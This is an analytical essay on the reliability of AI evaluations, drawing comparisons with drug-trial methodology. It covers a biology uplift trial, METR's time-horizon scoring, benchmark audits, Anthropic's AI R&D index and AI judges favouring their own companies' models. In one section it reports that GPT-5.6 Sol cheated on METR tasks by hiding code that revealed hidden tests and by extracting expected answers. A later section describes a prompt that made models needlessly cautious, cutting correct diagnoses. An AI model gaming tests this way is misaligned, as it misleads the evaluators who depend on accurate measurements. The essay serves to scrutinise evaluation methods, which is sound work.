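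All participants received four hours of general training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. That may not be enough to get the best from a model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although images could have helped them diagnose problems. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The developers' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers, were switched off, which made a danger easier to detect.

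The eight-week trial may have been too short. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells about six days sooner, so some of its members might have finished with more time. However, the researchers defined those steps after seeing how few participants had finished. This lead is therefore a reason to run a longer trial, but it isn't good evidence that AI would have raised the completion rate.

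The larger problem is that only nine people, four with AI and five without, completed the three core tasks. The planners had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the completion rate or reduced it by three-quarters.

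For a safety decision, it would be more useful to test whether AI raises the success rate by less than a stated margin, as in a non-inferiority trial. A rough calculation puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 7 percentage points in AI's favour, so the trial would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. There is no agreed margin, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

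The result for growing cells is suggestive but weak. The researchers tested four individual tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests. They also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI and give P values about half the usual size. In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

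The researchers changed some details during the study. After the sessions ended, they lowered the standard for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, which participants had received too little material to meet. They did this before learning who had used AI, and reported it in the paper. The researchers on Study 329 of paroxetine were far less open about their new outcomes.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the three companies whose models the trial tested. Those companies have an interest in a finding that AI gives novices little help. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Staff at several AI developers also helped with the design and operations. Hong and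 colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and declare no competing interests.

This is more disclosure than most of the drug trials gave, but a funder with a seat on the board that authorises publication has some of the influence that companies had in the protocols Kasenda and colleagues studied. There is little sign that this influence biased the trial. The safety classifiers were switched off and participants were offered the best models from three companies, which a sponsor hoping for a null result would be unlikely to choose. The low completion rate also seems to have surprised everyone, since outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

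The models also changed during the trial. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and received GPT-5 for roughly the last 12 of the 39 sessions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such updates as a threat to a trial's validity and recommends fixing the model version. Doing so would have given a clearer result, but for a product that users were already replacing. Drug trials rarely face this choice, because the compound stays the same throughout.

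The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

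## Scoring rules in tests of AI models

After a model finishes a test, the testers still have to decide which results count as successes. In June 2026, the outside tester METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got results from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

### Three time horizons for one model

The hours are a 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks that the model completes half the time. AISI's horizon is the same measure with an 80% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep working. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

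METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

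| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a test has ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours, and a model solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the testers drop those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. If the test has no tasks longer than 16 hours, the testers have to extrapolate to estimate a longer horizon, and small differences in the success rate then produce large differences in the estimate. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

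Each rule has a drawback. Counting a run with cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The right rule also depends on the question the test is meant to answer. An employer wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating, while someone worried about hacking may regard exploiting a bug as a dangerous skill in itself.

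METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, and METR writes that it did not change any conclusions because of their review. The case therefore gives no evidence that a developer biased a result, but it shows that a scoring rule can change a result about 24-fold without any false data. The creatinine and infection cut-offs in Pfizer's fever trial made a much smaller difference.

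METR's usual rule offers some protection because it predates Sol's results. But the rule depends on detecting cheating, and METR believes prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Full completion and partial credit

Developers who report their own scores can choose whether to give credit for unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0, for example, is a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Under full-completion scoring, a task counts only if the model meets every requirement. Under partial-credit scoring, the model also earns marks for the parts it gets right in tasks it doesn't finish.

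Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% by full completion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit. These figures don't establish which model was better, even though the second is three and a half times the first. A finished task earns full marks under both rules, so a model's partial-credit score can't be lower than its full-completion score. Opus 4.8's partial-credit score could be anywhere from 20.6% to nearly 100%, and Astra could have finished anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them.

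In OpenAI's launch table, the best Claude score on this benchmark was 2.4 points behind Astra's. This suggests that most of the apparent 52-point gap comes from the scoring rule or from differences between Claude models.

The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has ten tasks with five requirements each. One model meets four requirements in every task, and another meets all five in four tasks and none in the other six. With partial credit, the first model scores 80% and the second 40%. If only completed tasks count, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 40%.

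Neither full completion nor partial credit suits every task. A flight booking without the payment is useless, but a report with four of its five charts correct may save someone an hour. Partial credit also reveals progress earlier. A model that goes from meeting one of five requirements on each task to meeting four still scores zero under full completion, which could give false reassurance in a test for dangerous capabilities. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, very few novices completed all three core tasks, but most managed to grow cells. A developer could use partial credit in the results table it publishes at launch and full completion in its safety tests, and defend each choice separately.

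### What an audit of failures can find

A score also depends on whether the test marks answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's code solves them. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder's report, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

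It made sense to start with the failures because models will keep failing a problem if its test rejects good code, so reviewers find more faulty tests per hour there than in a random sample. For the same reason, the 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems. The audit shows that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty in this way. The models may not have solved all 82, because a model can write bad code for a problem whose test is also bad.

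An audit that covers only failures can't find tests that are too lenient, because wrong code that passes is counted as a success. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems. Reviewers examine the 100 failures, find that 40 were correct, and raise the score from 80% to 88%. If they had also examined the 400 passes and found 30 wrong solutions, the corrected score would be 82%. A developer that checks only its own model's failures can therefore raise the score but never lower it.

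OpenAI did not use the audit for that purpose. It argued for dropping the benchmark, and it also reported that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data, which makes scores too high. Still, a developer that decides when a benchmark is no longer useful has some influence over which results people keep comparing.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better procedure for medical AI, in which clinicians review the cases the automatic grader flagged and a random sample of those in which it found nothing wrong. The clinicians should not know the grader's verdict, since a wrong suggestion can mislead them. In a mammogram study the paper cites, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Programmers auditing a benchmark could likewise check both passes and failures without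 knowing which were which.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

Some results have no answer key. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research its model Claude was leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for the public to see what is happening inside AI companies.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They put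 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, just below the level that counts toward the index. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up to AL4, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. The comparison with February also depends on a consistent rater. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of commercial software that writes medical notes, in which changing only the AI grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The index's rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from a slight drift in the ratings, but a change in the rater's model or instructions could account for part of it.

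According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Mint describes the index as a prototype.

Which result Anthropic would prefer is much less clear than it is for a drug company testing its own pill. A high figure makes Claude look capable and supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. But it also suggests that the company's models are closer to a level that would require stronger safeguards.

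In an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

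In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR also carried out a wider assessment, using internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This fits with a growing role for Claude but doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because a company can speed up for other reasons and AI can lead a lot of work without making it faster.

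Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR itself describes as open to several interpretations.

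### Do AI judges favour their own company's models?

Developers also use AI judges, models that grade another system's answers against written criteria, because people can't mark thousands of long answers quickly enough. If a judge and the model it grades come from the same company, the judge may score its answers too high.

Some judges give high scores to every model, which makes favouritism harder for researchers to detect. Suppose company A's judge approves 80% of the answers from A's model and 60% of those from B's, while B's judge approves 70% of A's and 60% of B's. A's model leads by 20 points with A's judge and by 10 with B's. General leniency would raise both models' scores, so it can't explain the 10-point difference between those leads. A's judge may favour A's model, B's judge may favour B's, or both. Oostrom's calculation for rival drugs follows the same logic.

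Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, applied this idea to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. He took 50 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good answer would admit that information was missing or ask for it. Each model answered all 50 conversations and then judged all 200 answers, for a total of 800 verdicts.

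Afrasyab found that judges were more likely to approve answers from their own company's model, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The effect was about 10 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Leaving out each model's own judge changed which model appeared to give the fewest overconfident answers, though each model then had a different set of three judges.

The evidence for this favouritism is fairly weak. Afrasyab compared the real matching of four judges with four models against all 24 possible matchings. The real one showed the strongest favouritism, which gives a P value of 1 in 24, or 0.04. With four companies, this test cannot produce a lower P value, however large the effect. He also added the four-judge panel after reviewers had commented on the work. When he checked 33 of the shortened messages, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered, so some were poor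 tests of caution.

Afrasyab cites Pombal and colleagues, who similarly found that judges favoured their own answers even when the criteria were objective, which could shift scores on tests like HealthBench by several points. This may happen because a company trains all its models towards the same idea of a good answer, so its judge rewards the style that its other models have learned.

The choice of judge can affect results even without favouritism. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that told models to list the missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis without enough information. Four models answered 300 questions each, with and without the prompt. With an OpenAI model as judge, the share of unsafe, overconfident answers fell by 24.6 percentage points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. The drop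 was only 13.1 points when an Anthropic model judged the same answers.

The OpenAI judge did not clearly favour its own company's model. Without the special prompt, it marked 46.3% of GPT-5.5's answers as unsafe, compared with 12.0% of those from xAI's Grok 4.3, and by its scores the prompt improved Claude more than GPT-5.5. The judge may still have favoured GPT-5.5, which might have done even worse with another judge, but any favouritism was too weak to put OpenAI's model first.

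That judge was mainly too strict. When checked against doctors who did not know its verdicts, it flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. This error rate can't apply to the whole study, because the judge would then have flagged at least 45% of the answers in every group, and it flagged only 24.7% with the special prompt. The samples the doctors reviewed were evidently harder than average, so the comparison shows that the judge overstates the danger but not by how much.

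The study's definition of safety also rewarded needless caution. On questions that contained enough information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% with the prompt, because the models did not commit to a diagnosis. A developer that reported only the safety score would be reporting an improvement, even though many users would find the product worse.

The AI judges in the earlier study were too lenient. On a sample of 50 answers, the four judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The 18-point gap between the clinicians was wider than the own-company effect for GPT-5.5, so human markers are also an imperfect standard.

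These effects are small beside the range of METR's time horizons, but models are often only a few points apart. Astra led Claude by 2.5 points on HealthBench Professional, which an OpenAI model graded. If a grading model can favour its own company's models by several points, that could account for the whole lead. OpenAI could check this cheaply by having another company's model grade the saved answers, since it wouldn't have to run the tested models again.

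Using judges from several companies would reduce the favouritism but not the errors that the judges share. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of a system that helps doctors treat children, in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. When asked for a pass or fail, the AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
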